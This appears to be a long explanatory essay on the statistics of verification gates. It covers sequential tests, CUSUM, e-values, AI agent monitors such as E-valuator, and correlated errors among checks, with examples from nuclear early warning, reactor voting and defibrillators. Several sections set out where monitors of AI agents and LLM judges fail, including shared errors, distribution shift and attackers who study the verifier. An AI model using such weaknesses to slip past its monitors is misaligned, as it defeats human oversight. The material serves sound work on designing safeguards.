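Wald's boundaries stay the same however long the test lasts. This makes sense if another check is always available at the same cost. But suppose the hospital program has time for only a few more checks before the ransomware reaches the backups. Ignoring the cost of delay before that moment, the best boundaries are:

| Checks still possible | Leave connected below | Disconnect above |
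|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 90% |
| 1 | 5% | 66% |
| 0 | 30% | 30% |

After three positive checks, with the probability at 84%, the program should keep checking if it has time for two more checks but disconnect if it has time for only one. Early on, it can require strong evidence because it will have other chances to act. When no checks are left, it has to choose the option with the lower expected loss, so the two boundaries for stopping meet at a single threshold.

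*Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines* (Frazier and Yu, 2007) proves a general version in which the decision-maker does not know exactly when the deadline will come. Each moment of waiting carries a fixed penalty, and the chance that the deadline arrives in the next moment rises over time. The range of probabilities in which it is worth continuing never widens, and it eventually closes if the deadline is certain to come. This is because waiting becomes riskier over time, while each new observation provides evidence of the same strength.

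The proof assumes that missing the deadline is at least half as bad as a wrong decision. A guess between two equally likely hypotheses is wrong half the time, so if missing the deadline is less than half as bad, letting time run out can be better than guessing. Frazier and Yu note that the range may then widen. Whether a gate meets the assumption depends on its default. If the default does little harm, there is less reason to lower the gate's threshold.

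Other changes can justify raising the threshold over time. *Under Pressure* (Camboni and Durandard, 2024) extends the analysis to problems in which the time pressure, the speed of learning or the decision-maker's patience changes. The range narrows when the decision-maker's prospects get worse over time and widens when they improve. For example, if an analyst who can check much faster is about to join, the hospital program should require stronger evidence to disconnect as her arrival gets closer. A designer should therefore lower the threshold over time only if waiting is becoming more harmful or less informative.

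### Monitoring for a change

In the cases so far, an alarm starts the checks, and the attack is either real or not from the beginning. A program that monitors the network continuously may instead run for months before an attack begins. If it added up all the evidence, the quiet months would count as evidence against the attack. In the hospital example, a positive check adds 2.1 on a logarithmic scale and a negative one subtracts 1.5. After 100 negative checks the total would be about −150, and it would take 73 positive checks in a row to bring it back above zero.

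The CUSUM procedure, short for "cumulative sum", avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero. The British statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for quality control in factories. Walter Shewhart's earlier control charts judged each measurement separately, and Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, explain that this can be slow to reveal small changes. CUSUM combines successive readings as follows:

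1. Start with a total of 0.
2. Take a reading and add the logarithm of its likelihood ratio.
3. If the total is negative, set it back to 0.
4. If the total has reached the threshold h, raise the alarm. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

With a threshold of 5, the hospital program might produce this sequence:

| Reading | − | − | + | − | + | + | + |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 6.8 |

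The isolated positive reading does not trigger an alarm, but three in a row shortly afterwards do. The two negative readings at the start do not affect when the alarm triggers.

Raising h makes false alarms rarer but delays the detection of real attacks. The exchange is favourable. According to *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), setting h to the natural logarithm of a number γ guarantees an average of at least γ readings before a false alarm. The detection delay grows only in proportion to h. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, show that for high thresholds it is roughly h divided by the average amount a reading adds to the total after the change. In the hospital example that amount is about 1.36, and with a reading every five minutes the approximate results are:

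| Guaranteed average time before a false alarm | Threshold h | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100 readings (8 hours) | 4.6 | 17 minutes |
| 1,000 readings (3.5 days) | 6.9 | 25 minutes |
| 10,000 readings (35 days) | 9.2 | 34 minutes |

Each tenfold increase in the guaranteed time adds only about eight minutes to the delay, because the readings are informative. The same increase adds much more delay when the readings are weak. Xie and colleagues illustrate CUSUM with noisy measurements whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after the 500th. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the change 60 measurements later, while with a threshold of 1 it gave a false alarm at measurement 112. For a change this small, a tenfold increase in the guaranteed time adds about 460 measurements to the expected delay. A designer may gain more by improving the readings than by adjusting the threshold.

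For a given average time before a false alarm, a slightly modified version of CUSUM also provably has the shortest worst-case average delay in detecting a change. As with Wald's test, this assumes independent readings and known distributions before and after the change. Language models fit these assumptions poorly because each part of a conversation depends on what came before. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) instead recommends looking for a change in how the next reading depends on the earlier ones.

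CUSUM can still be useful when the theorem does not apply exactly. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) compared how soon different methods detected that a model had started inventing facts, with all of them set to the same average time before a false alarm. Adding CUSUM to a per-token score shortened the delay by 4.5 tokens. Replacing a simple score with a better one had already shortened it by 12.9 tokens.

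### Evidence that remains valid however often the gate looks

Many common statistical tests assume that a fixed amount of data is tested once. A verification gate runs its test repeatedly, and each run is another chance for a false alarm. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, applied to 20 independent batches of data, will raise at least one false alarm 64% of the time.

*Who Drifted* (2026) measured this problem in monitors for an AI model that grades other models' answers. The monitors were meant to raise an alarm if the grader's standards changed. One monitor repeatedly applied a conventional test to the most recent results. On two datasets, it raised an alarm in 75% and 67% of the cases where nothing had changed. A monitor based on e-values raised a false alarm in 3% of such cases and detected between 83% and 100% of the real changes. A method related to CUSUM also kept false alarms low,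 but it detected a subtle shift towards lenient grading only 8% of the time on one dataset and 40% on the other.

An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if a chosen hypothesis, called the null hypothesis, is true. It resembles the payout from a one-unit bet against the null hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler cannot expect to make money. If the gambler reinvests all the winnings in a series of such bets, each payout multiplies their wealth. If that wealth becomes very large, the null hypothesis is probably false.

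The likelihood ratios in the hospital example are e-values for the null hypothesis that the alarm is false. Under that hypothesis, a check gives a ratio of 8 with probability 0.1 and 2/9 with probability 0.9, so the average is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. The running product in Wald's test is therefore the wealth of a gambler who bets that the attack is real.

If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the running product *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α, a result known as Ville's inequality. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) contrasts this with Markov's inequality, which gives a similar bound for the product at one fixed time but not over its whole history. To limit wrongful disconnections to at most 1% of false alarms, the hospital program can disconnect when the product reaches 100. This limit holds even if the program evaluates the product after every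 check, stops early or continues for longer than planned.

The limit holds even if the designer is wrong about how real attacks behave, although detection may then be slow. But the designer must be right about how often checks are positive in false alarms. If the rate is 20% instead of 10%, the average ratio in false alarms is (0.2 × 8) + (0.8 × 2/9), or about 1.8. An e-value's average can be at most 1, so the ratio is no longer an e-value. The chance of a wrongful disconnection rises from about 0.4% to more than 4%, which is above the 1% limit. E-values account for repeated looks at the evidence but do not correct for wrong assumptions about the checks.

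### E-valuator and a simpler rival

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to AI agents. After each step the agent takes, another model, called a verifier, scores how well the task is going. E-valuator uses these scores to decide whether to continue or stop the run. Its null hypothesis is that the agent will succeed, so a false alarm is a wrongful hold, stopping a run that would have produced a correct answer.

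The method compares, as a ratio, how probable the scores so far would be in a failing run and in a successful one. It uses the probability of the whole sequence, so the scores do not have to be independent. The exact probabilities are unknown, so the researchers train a simple statistical model for each step to predict success from the scores so far, and use its predictions to estimate the ratio.

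An estimated ratio may not average 1 in successful runs, so Ville's inequality no longer guarantees a limit on false alarms. The researchers therefore choose the threshold from data. They record the highest ratio reached in each of a separate set of successful runs, then set the threshold high enough that, with a chosen level of confidence, only a small share of future successful runs will cross it. This still limits the total false-alarm rate over a run of any length. To keep that rate at or below 1% with 95% confidence, the method needs at least 299 successful runs.

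The researchers tested E-valuator with three agents on six sets of mathematics and general questions, and it kept false alarms within the chosen limit throughout. These are the results for one set of questions when the limit was 40%:

| Method | Failing runs stopped | Successful runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's scores used directly | 84% | 60% |
| Estimated ratio with a threshold close to Ville's | 84% | 41% |
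| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
| Verifier's scores with a threshold chosen from data | 36% | 12% |

Among the methods that stayed within the 40% limit, E-valuator stopped the most failing runs, but that limit is very loose for a gate. The savings were also modest. On a set of mathematics problems, E-valuator saved 16% of the tokens but lost 14% of the correct answers. The other methods saved less than 2% of the tokens when they retained as many correct answers.

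In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) asked whether this machinery is necessary. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time the verifier's score falls below a fixed threshold, which they set using runs with known outcomes. They compared it with two versions of E-valuator on two language models' solutions to mathematics problems and on two collections of harmful text and conversations.

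The version of E-valuator that relied directly on Ville's inequality exceeded the permitted false-alarm rate in one setting, on solutions by the small model Mistral-7B when the limit was 5% or 10%. These strict limits matter most for a gate. The version with a threshold chosen from data stayed within its limits, as did the simple monitor.

Neither approach was clearly better at catching failures. On the mathematics problems, a cautious version of the simple monitor caught about as many as the E-valuator version that met its guarantee. E-valuator caught more on one harmful-text collection, and the simple monitor caught more on the other. The simple monitor raised its alarms earlier, on average after about half of the solution in the mathematics test. This comparison is not decisive, because each average includes only the failures that the method caught, so a method that also catches difficult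 cases near the end will appear slower. Still, a designer should try a single well-chosen threshold before building anything more complicated.

The quality of the scores made a larger difference. Schirmer and colleagues replaced the mathematics verifier with a signal that was already available, the model's own confidence in the words it was producing. At a false-alarm limit of about 30%, the share of wrong solutions caught fell from over 90% to around 50%. In one collection of conversations where people tried to provoke harmful answers, a general-purpose safety classifier caught fewer than 80% of the failures at every setting. A classifier trained specifically for the other collection caught nearly all the failures there.

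Both methods assume that the runs used to set the threshold resemble those the monitor will check later. An update to the agent, a new kind of task or an attacker who has studied the verifier can invalidate the guarantee without visible sign. The guaranteed rate is also an average over all runs, so the monitor may do much worse on an unusual group of runs.

The main experiments limit how often a monitor stops good runs, but a gate on dangerous actions usually has more need to limit how often it misses bad ones. Sadhuka and colleagues note that a user could swap the two hypotheses to limit misses instead. Schirmer and colleagues set their simple monitor's threshold this way for the mathematics problems. The monitor kept missed failures within the chosen limit but raised many false alarms when the limit was strict. Setting the threshold this way requires examples of failures instead of successes.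 Wrong answers to mathematics problems are plentiful, but few organisations have hundreds of recorded catastrophes.

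## Guarding against evidence that only looks conclusive

In the hospital example, three positive checks raised the probability of an attack from 1% to 84%, but that calculation assumed that the checks err independently. If all three rely on the same broken sensor, the second and third add almost nothing to the first. A common fault is a single failure that makes several seemingly separate checks wrong in the same way. It produces false certainty, which is high confidence that the evidence does not justify.

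### How a common fault limits confidence

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculated how a small chance that all the evidence shares a fault changes the conclusion. In one example, each witness tries to pick out the culprit from a police line-up of six people, one of whom is the suspect. Using earlier experiments, the researchers estimated that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They then supposed that one line-up in 100 is biased, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description, and that each witness at a biased line-up picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not.

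If the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent beforehand, there are four ways in which n witnesses could all pick the suspect:

- guilty, fair line-up: 0.495 × 0.52ⁿ
- innocent, fair line-up: 0.495 × 0.13ⁿ
- guilty, biased line-up: 0.005 × 0.9ⁿ
- innocent, biased line-up: 0.005 × 0.9ⁿ

The probability of guilt is the sum of the two guilty cases divided by the sum of all four.

| Witnesses who all pick the suspect | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
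|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of guilt if every line-up is fair | 80% | 98% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| Probability of guilt if 1 in 100 is biased | 79% | 94% | 88% | 59% |

With the 1% chance of bias, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% after three witnesses, so no number of unanimous witnesses can give 95% certainty. Because witnesses make mistakes, ten of them would all pick a guilty suspect in only about 0.14% of fair line-ups, compared with 35% of biased ones. Unanimity among ten witnesses is therefore strong evidence that something is wrong with the line-up. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability peaks at five witnesses, and ten who agree are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

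Gunn and colleagues point out that under ancient Jewish law, a court of 23 judges acquitted a defendant in a capital case if all of them voted to convict. Their model gives this rule some statistical support, but the exact figures are unreliable because judges who discuss a case do not vote independently. For automated decisions, the researchers recommend an upper threshold as well as a lower one, so that a system does not act on suspiciously consistent evidence.

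The hospital program needs one too. Suppose real attacks still cause one alarm in 100, and one alarm in 200 comes from a stuck sensor that gives a positive result on every check although there is no attack.

| Positive checks in a row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an attack, no stuck sensors | 7.5% | 39% | 84% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Probability of an attack, 1 alarm in 200 from a stuck sensor | 7.2% | 30.1% | 46.1% | 44.5% | 29.5% | 17.7% |

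The probability now peaks near 46% after the third positive and then falls. If the threshold is 30%, a program with no other source of evidence should disconnect the network after three positives but not after seven.

The limit depends on how common the fault is compared with real attacks. Several positives rule out almost all ordinary false alarms, leaving real attacks (1 in 100) and stuck sensors (1 in 200). Even a check that never missed an attack could not raise the odds of a real attack above 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. This check misses a fifth of attacks each time, so a longer run of positives makes a stuck sensor more likely.

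Evidence from a different source can raise the probability past the limit. Suppose that after three positives the program looks for encrypted files in the backups, without using the sensor. If this check also has a likelihood ratio of 8, and a stuck sensor doesn't affect it, a positive result raises the probability from 46% to about 87%. A fourth positive from the sensor would have lowered the probability slightly from 46%. The program would do even better to switch sources after two sensor positives. A positive from the backups would then bring the probability to 78%, compared with 46% after a third positive from the sensor.

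Another remedy is to make the fault rarer. Gunn and colleagues give the example of cryptographic software that tests whether a number is prime. Each round of a standard test wrongly accepts a non-prime number at most a quarter of the time, so 64 rounds should reduce the risk to about 3 in 10³⁹. But a stray memory error could change the program so that it accepts every number. They estimate the chance of this at about 2.6 in 10¹³ for a program that has been in memory for a month. After about 21 rounds, that risk is larger than the risk from the test, and further rounds are nearly useless. Error-correcting memory lowers the risk far more than any number of extra rounds.

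### Voting between channels

Nuclear reactors have protection systems that automatically shut them down when a measurement such as pressure leaves its safe range. Several channels, each with its own sensor and electronics, take the same measurement, and the system counts how many show an unsafe value. A one-of-two system shuts the reactor down if either channel does, while a two-of-three system requires at least two.

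Let f be the probability that a channel votes for a shutdown when nothing is wrong, and m the probability that it fails to vote for one in an emergency. If both are small and the channels err independently, the approximate error rates are:

| Voting rule | Wrongful action | Wrongful hold | Both rates if f = m = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | f | m | 1% and 1% |
| One of two | 2f | m² | 2% and 0.01% |
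| Two of two | f² | 2m | 0.01% and 2% |
| Two of three | 3f² | 3m² | 0.03% and 0.03% |

One-of-two voting makes a missed emergency very unlikely but doubles the needless shutdowns, and two-of-two voting does the opposite. Two-of-three voting makes both errors about 33 times rarer than with a single channel, and it still works if any one channel fails completely.

All three channels can also share a fault. A technician may have adjusted every sensor with the same inaccurate instrument, or every channel may run software with the same bug. If a shared fault makes all three channels miss one emergency in 1,000, the rate of missed emergencies under two-of-three voting rises from 0.03% to about 0.13%. The shared fault causes more than three-quarters of these misses, although it is ten times rarer than an ordinary channel error.

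Adding channels hardly helps. With three-of-five voting, independent errors would cause a missed emergency only 0.001% of the time, but the total miss rate would still be about 0.10%. Halving the chance of the common fault while keeping three channels would lower the total to 0.08%. An engineer might do this by having different people maintain the channels, using equipment from different manufacturers, or measuring a second quantity that also changes in an emergency. These measures work only to the extent that the channels are separate. A pressure sensor and a temperature sensor can still fail together if they share a power supply.

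### False alarms of nuclear attack

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast may take less than half as long. The people who run early-warning systems therefore have only minutes to decide whether an alarm is real. Three Cold War alarms show different ways the evidence can mislead them.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a large Soviet missile attack. So did screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles. Fighter aircraft took off. Officers then contacted the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and established within about six minutes that there was no attack. Data from a test scenario had entered the live warning system. The matching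 screens were not independent evidence of an attack, because the same computer supplied them all. Checking with the stations exposed the error because the fault was downstream of their sensors.

On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and soon afterwards 220. Bomber crews started their engines. The displays at different command posts did not match, and NORAD's sensors had detected nothing, so officers called off the alert within minutes. A similar alarm followed three days later. A faulty chip in a communications device had been putting the digit 2 into messages where the missile count should have been zero.

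On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missile launches with the "highest" confidence, while a siren sounded and a red screen flashed, according to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019). Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, put the chance of a real attack at 50/50. About five minutes after the alarm began, he reported a malfunction to his superiors. He later explained that a first strike would have involved far more than five missiles. Ground radars, which could detect missiles only later in flight, never picked up any. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket engines.

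The same conditions that cause a satellite system to report one false launch can cause it to report five, so the five reported launches were not five independent pieces of evidence. The "highest" confidence level was the system's own estimate, which did not account for the possibility that the sensors were detecting something other than missiles. Petrov's estimate did account for it, but a gate that depends on one officer doubting his equipment is fragile, and the good outcome in 1983 does not show that another officer would have done the same.

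In 1983 the lack of radar detections was useful only once any missiles would have come into view. A missing signal is evidence when it is more likely under one hypothesis than under the other, and it can point towards an attack as well as away from one. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) modelled when an intelligence analyst should issue a warning, allowing for signals that depend on each other and sources that may be unreliable. They applied the model to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 and found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence had carried considerable information, which analysts at the time misinterpreted.

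### Requiring two kinds of sensor

The United States requires two physically different kinds of sensor to confirm a missile attack before it retaliates, a rule called dual phenomenology. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines soon after launch, and ground radars detect the missiles later in flight. Sunlight on clouds can cause a false alarm from an infrared sensor, but it does not produce a radar echo that looks like a missile. The rule is a form of two-of-two voting. It makes a wrongful launch much less likely, but a failure of either sensor type can prevent confirmation, and waiting for the radars takes several minutes.

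A US military instruction from 2011, which may since have been superseded, applies the rule by rating the warning system's coverage on its ability to detect launches with both infrared sensors and radar, as Hayes (2026) explains in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. The instruction sets a different standard for short-range missiles aimed at troops abroad, which arrive so quickly that commanders want the fastest possible report and accept more false ones. The difference makes sense because taking shelter needlessly does far less harm than launching nuclear weapons needlessly.

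Some other safeguards in the instruction give less protection against a fault that affects both checks. The system is meant to have two satellites watch each area from different angles, which improves tracking, but both detect infrared light, so the same phenomenon might cause a false detection in both. In peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions to release a report of a short-range missile launch. This prevents accidental releases, but an operator who believes a false alarm will take both actions. Hayes also points out that the systems for long-range and short-range missiles share satellites and ground equipment, so one failure could affect both.

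Most alarms end long before they reach a president. Hayes cites figures from the early 1980s, when officers held four times as many conferences to evaluate possible threats as in the late 1970s. Only six events led to the next level, a threat assessment conference.

China has built both infrared satellites and large warning radars, so it could apply the same rule, but Richter and Tom (2026) conclude in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* that it probably does not. They found that Chinese military writing strongly emphasizes reacting quickly and discusses false alarms mostly as a technical problem. They also found many studies on data fusion, in which software combines several sensors' measurements into a single verdict.

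Fusion reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor, works faster and can continue if a sensor fails. But the operator may no longer be able to tell whether the satellites and the radars would each have indicated the same thing separately. In 1979, officers exposed the false alarm by checking the individual sensors. A fused result makes that harder unless the system also keeps a separate assessment from each type of sensor.

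The evidence about China is indirect. Richter and Tom acknowledge that outsiders cannot assess the matter with high confidence, and a government might have a strict rule but not let its researchers publish anything about it. Chinese experts know about the Cold War cases. In 2021, one cited the alarms of 1980 and 1983 in the military's newspaper to argue against automated retaliation. In 2024, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but this does not guarantee that the person deciding will have two independent sources of evidence.

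### Launching on warning or waiting for proof

Even a good warning system leaves open whether a country should ever launch on warning alone. The United States has kept this option since 1979 under the name "launch under attack". According to *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023), land-based missiles had to be able to launch within 30 minutes of a reliable warning, and the launch sequence takes at least five. That leaves at most 25 minutes to detect the attack, assess it, reach the president and decide.

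The case for the option is that waiting could be disastrous if the warning is true. Incoming missiles could destroy land-based missiles in their silos, kill the president or cut communications with the forces. An enemy that expected this might be more willing to strike first.

Falcone and colleagues favour "decide under attack", an idea from the retired admiral James Winnefeld. The president could respond to a warning with a delayed order to retaliate. The president could cancel the order if the warning proved false, and the forces could carry it out if the attack proved real, even if the president had died or lost contact with them. Falcone and colleagues also cite simulations in which hundreds of land-based missiles survive a first strike, which would weaken the original reason for launching early.

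In the threshold formula, the disagreement is over how much harm a wrongful hold does, which here means failing to launch before the missiles land. If enough weapons would survive and somebody could still order their use, that error does less harm, and the evidence threshold for launching on warning should be higher. A country with a small or vulnerable arsenal has more reason to launch early, so it also runs a greater risk from false alarms.

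Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might exploit a delayed order by faking a convincing warning on several systems, waiting for the president to give the order, and then disrupting communications so that nobody can cancel it. They reply that if there has been no real attack, other means of communication should still work. The danger also depends on how the order is written. An order that takes effect unless somebody cancels it could turn a communications failure into a nuclear war. Requiring confirmed nuclear explosions before the order takes effect would be safer, and the United States already has satellite sensors to detect them.

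The Soviet Union may have built a system like this, known as Perimeter. Horowitz and colleagues describe it from interviews with former Soviet officers, whose accounts differ. Leaders would have switched it on in a crisis. Its sensors for light, radiation, ground shaking and pressure would then have monitored Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If it detected one, it would have checked for communications with the military's General Staff and allowed between about 15 minutes and an hour for an order to halt. The four kinds of sensor protect well against a false detection, but silence from the General Staff could mean either that its members were dead or that a cable had broken.

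AI may introduce faults shared between sources of evidence that are harder to find. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI used in surveillance, intelligence analysis and conventional weapons could shape what leaders believe in a nuclear crisis without their knowing it. For example, an intelligence report and a satellite assessment may look like independent evidence when the same model helped interpret both.

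### Asking the same AI model twice

A gate for AI agents often has to rely on a model's judgement, such as whether a document contains what the agent reports. Asking the model to rate its confidence may not help, since models can be overconfident. A common alternative is to ask for a second judgement and let the agent proceed only if the two judgements match.

*PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) tests a verification gate for agents that check records against an organisation's requirements, for instance whether a report of a software flaw is ready for investigation. Before the agent starts, the system fixes which combinations of checks are enough for each conclusion. A separate program records the results and refuses any conclusion they do not support. On 480 tasks where ordinary code could carry out every check exactly, an agent that saw the requirements and its own results but had no gate reached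 unsupported conclusions 26.7% of the time. With the gate, it reached none.

The gate stopped helping when some of the checks required a model to interpret text. On 240 such tasks, 4.6% of the conclusions that got through were unsupported, about the same as the 4.2% without the gate. The gate applied its rules correctly, but to wrong judgements from the model.

Khosravi and Huo then had the same model judge each passage again. The second request contained only the text and the condition to check, without the first answer or the reasoning behind it. The system accepted a judgement only if both answers matched.

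| | One judgement | Two agreeing judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an unsupported conclusion | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Wrong judgements among those accepted | 30 of 298 | 6 of 222 |
| Average score for supported conclusions, out of 100 | 57.5 | 55.1 |

The added safety required little extra computing, about 1.2 more model calls and 3.6% more tokens per task. The larger drawback was wrongful holds, as the second judgement blocked 46 right answers along with 19 wrong ones. This lowered the score because the agent often had to settle for a weaker conclusion than the evidence supported.

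The second judgement agreed with 216 of the 262 right answers (82%) and with 6 of the 25 wrong ones (24%). Agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 3.4, which makes it useful but far from conclusive evidence that an answer is right. The second judgement disagreed with all 12 wrong answers about clinical trial records, but with only 7 of the 13 about security advisories. The two unsupported conclusions that remained had also appeared in the first run, and both involved product names in the text that differed from the official names in the registry. A fresh start can remove errors that vary between attempts, but not an interpretation that the model repeats every time.

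### Whether different AI checkers share errors

When one copy of a model fails at a task, another copy can be very likely to fail at it too. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) gave 6,000 retail and financial tasks to two agents running the same small Mistral model, with the first handing its work to the second. The agents failed on 39.4% and 37.2% of the tasks. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6%, but both failed on 36.3%. Both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one did.

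This may be partly because the second agent received bad work from the first. But copies of the model that worked separately also shared more than 80% of their failures. Using a different model for one agent weakened the association, though it remained strong. Choosing that model from a different company made no reliable further difference. The main comparison included only one replacement from the same company and one from another, and the replacements differed in ability as well as origin, so it is weak evidence about companies in general.

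Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of short texts relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. He used a formula for the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

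The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. A gate that treated a unanimous panel as overwhelming evidence would therefore make about one error in every 11 unanimous verdicts on such material, instead of one in 10,000. The material was unusually difficult because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. Kohli also counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the "shared errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose.

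Changing the kind of checker may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of automatic grader and found that both tended to make mistakes in the same places. Possible explanations include similar training and unwritten conventions in the human grading, but the data could not distinguish between these.

Researchers disagree about how much it helps to combine models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models with the same developer or underlying design. Errors were also more correlated between more accurate models, so better checkers may be less independent.

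Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a lower correlation may achieve little. If two checkers each accept a share p of false claims, and r is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Suppose two checkers each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, 1% of false claims get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 4.2% do. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%, but halving each checker's error rate while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces it to 2.0%.

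Measurements on 15 models fit this pattern. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read from a model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A designer choosing a second checker should therefore look first at its accuracy, then measure how often both checkers are wrong on the same cases. A checker from another developer is worth trying, but a different developer is not evidence that the checker is independent.

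Measuring joint errors normally requires cases with known answers, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some joint errors without such cases. They gave both checkers a claim and its opposite, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both checkers accept both statements, they share an error, even if nobody has worked out which statement is true. The method gives only a minimum because it can't distinguish two checkers that accept the false statement and reject the true one from two that are right. If checkers have been trained to answer such pairs consistently, they rarely contradict themselves, so the method may miss nearly all the errors they share.

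## Acting quickly on overwhelming evidence and choosing what happens when time runs out

A gate with one fixed delay responds as slowly to a catastrophe as to a mild warning. Graded delay shortens the wait when the evidence is stronger or the danger is greater. When the evidence is strong, further checks are unlikely to change the decision. Microsoft's Defender, for example, can isolate a laptop immediately because its detectors are nearly always right. When the danger is great, each second of waiting does more damage, so a gate may have to act quickly even on evidence that is no better than usual. A defibrillator has to treat an extremely fast heartbeat within seconds mainly because the patient may not survive a longer check.

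### Graded delay in implanted defibrillators

An implanted defibrillator treats dangerously fast rhythms that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. It can give a short burst of rapid pacing, which is painless, or an electric shock. Doctors call the treatment inappropriate if the fast rhythm started elsewhere, because those rhythms are usually less dangerous.

MADIT-RIT, a trial published in 2012, randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three groups of settings for their new defibrillators. The patients were at high risk but had no history of dangerous ventricular rhythms. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* gives these delays before treatment:

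| Heart rate (beats a minute) | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170–199 | 2.5 seconds | No treatment, monitoring only | 60 seconds |
| 200–249 | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 250 or more | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

The delayed settings use three graded delays. The high-rate settings instead rule out treatment below 200 beats a minute, however long the rhythm lasts.

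| Result | Conventional (514 patients) | High-rate (500) | Delayed (486) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate treatment | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Hazard ratio (95% interval) | – | 0.21 (0.13–0.34) | 0.24 (0.15–0.40) |
| Appropriate treatment | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Death | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |
| Hazard ratio (95% interval) | – | 0.45 (0.24–0.85) | 0.56 (0.30–1.02) |
| Fainting | 4.5% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

Each hazard ratio compares how quickly an event occurred in one of the new groups with how quickly it occurred in the conventional group. Patients with the delayed settings received inappropriate treatment at about a quarter of the conventional rate. Their death rate was also lower, but the interval for that ratio just includes 1, so the difference could be due to chance. Only the high-rate group had a statistically significant reduction in deaths.

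Appropriate treatment also fell, from 22% of patients in the conventional group to 6% in the delayed group. The conventional devices had correctly identified ventricular rhythms in these cases, but many of those rhythms would have stopped without treatment. *State of the art of ICD programming* mentions an earlier trial in which 34% of fast ventricular rhythms ended during the roughly 3.3 seconds the device took to charge for a shock. A correct diagnosis therefore did not show that treatment was necessary. Waiting provided evidence, unavailable at the start, about whether the rhythm would last.

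Any device that waits longer will treat fewer rhythms, so fewer treatments alone would not prove that the delay helped. It matters more whether patients came to harm during the wait. The share who received appropriate shocks hardly changed, and fainting was not significantly more common. But few patients fainted, so the trial could have missed a real increase. The American College of Cardiology's *Review of Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality with ICD Programming* gives a hazard ratio for fainting of 1.09 in the delayed group, with a confidence interval from 0.58 to 2.05, which is compatible with anything from a large reduction to a doubling.

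### Why fewer patients died

The differences in deaths are based on small numbers. The percentages correspond to about 34 deaths in the conventional group, 16 in the high-rate group and 21 in the delayed group. The American College of Cardiology called the findings "hypothesis generating". Stuart reported in *AHA*, from the American Heart Association's meeting, that the defibrillator maker Boston Scientific funded the trial.

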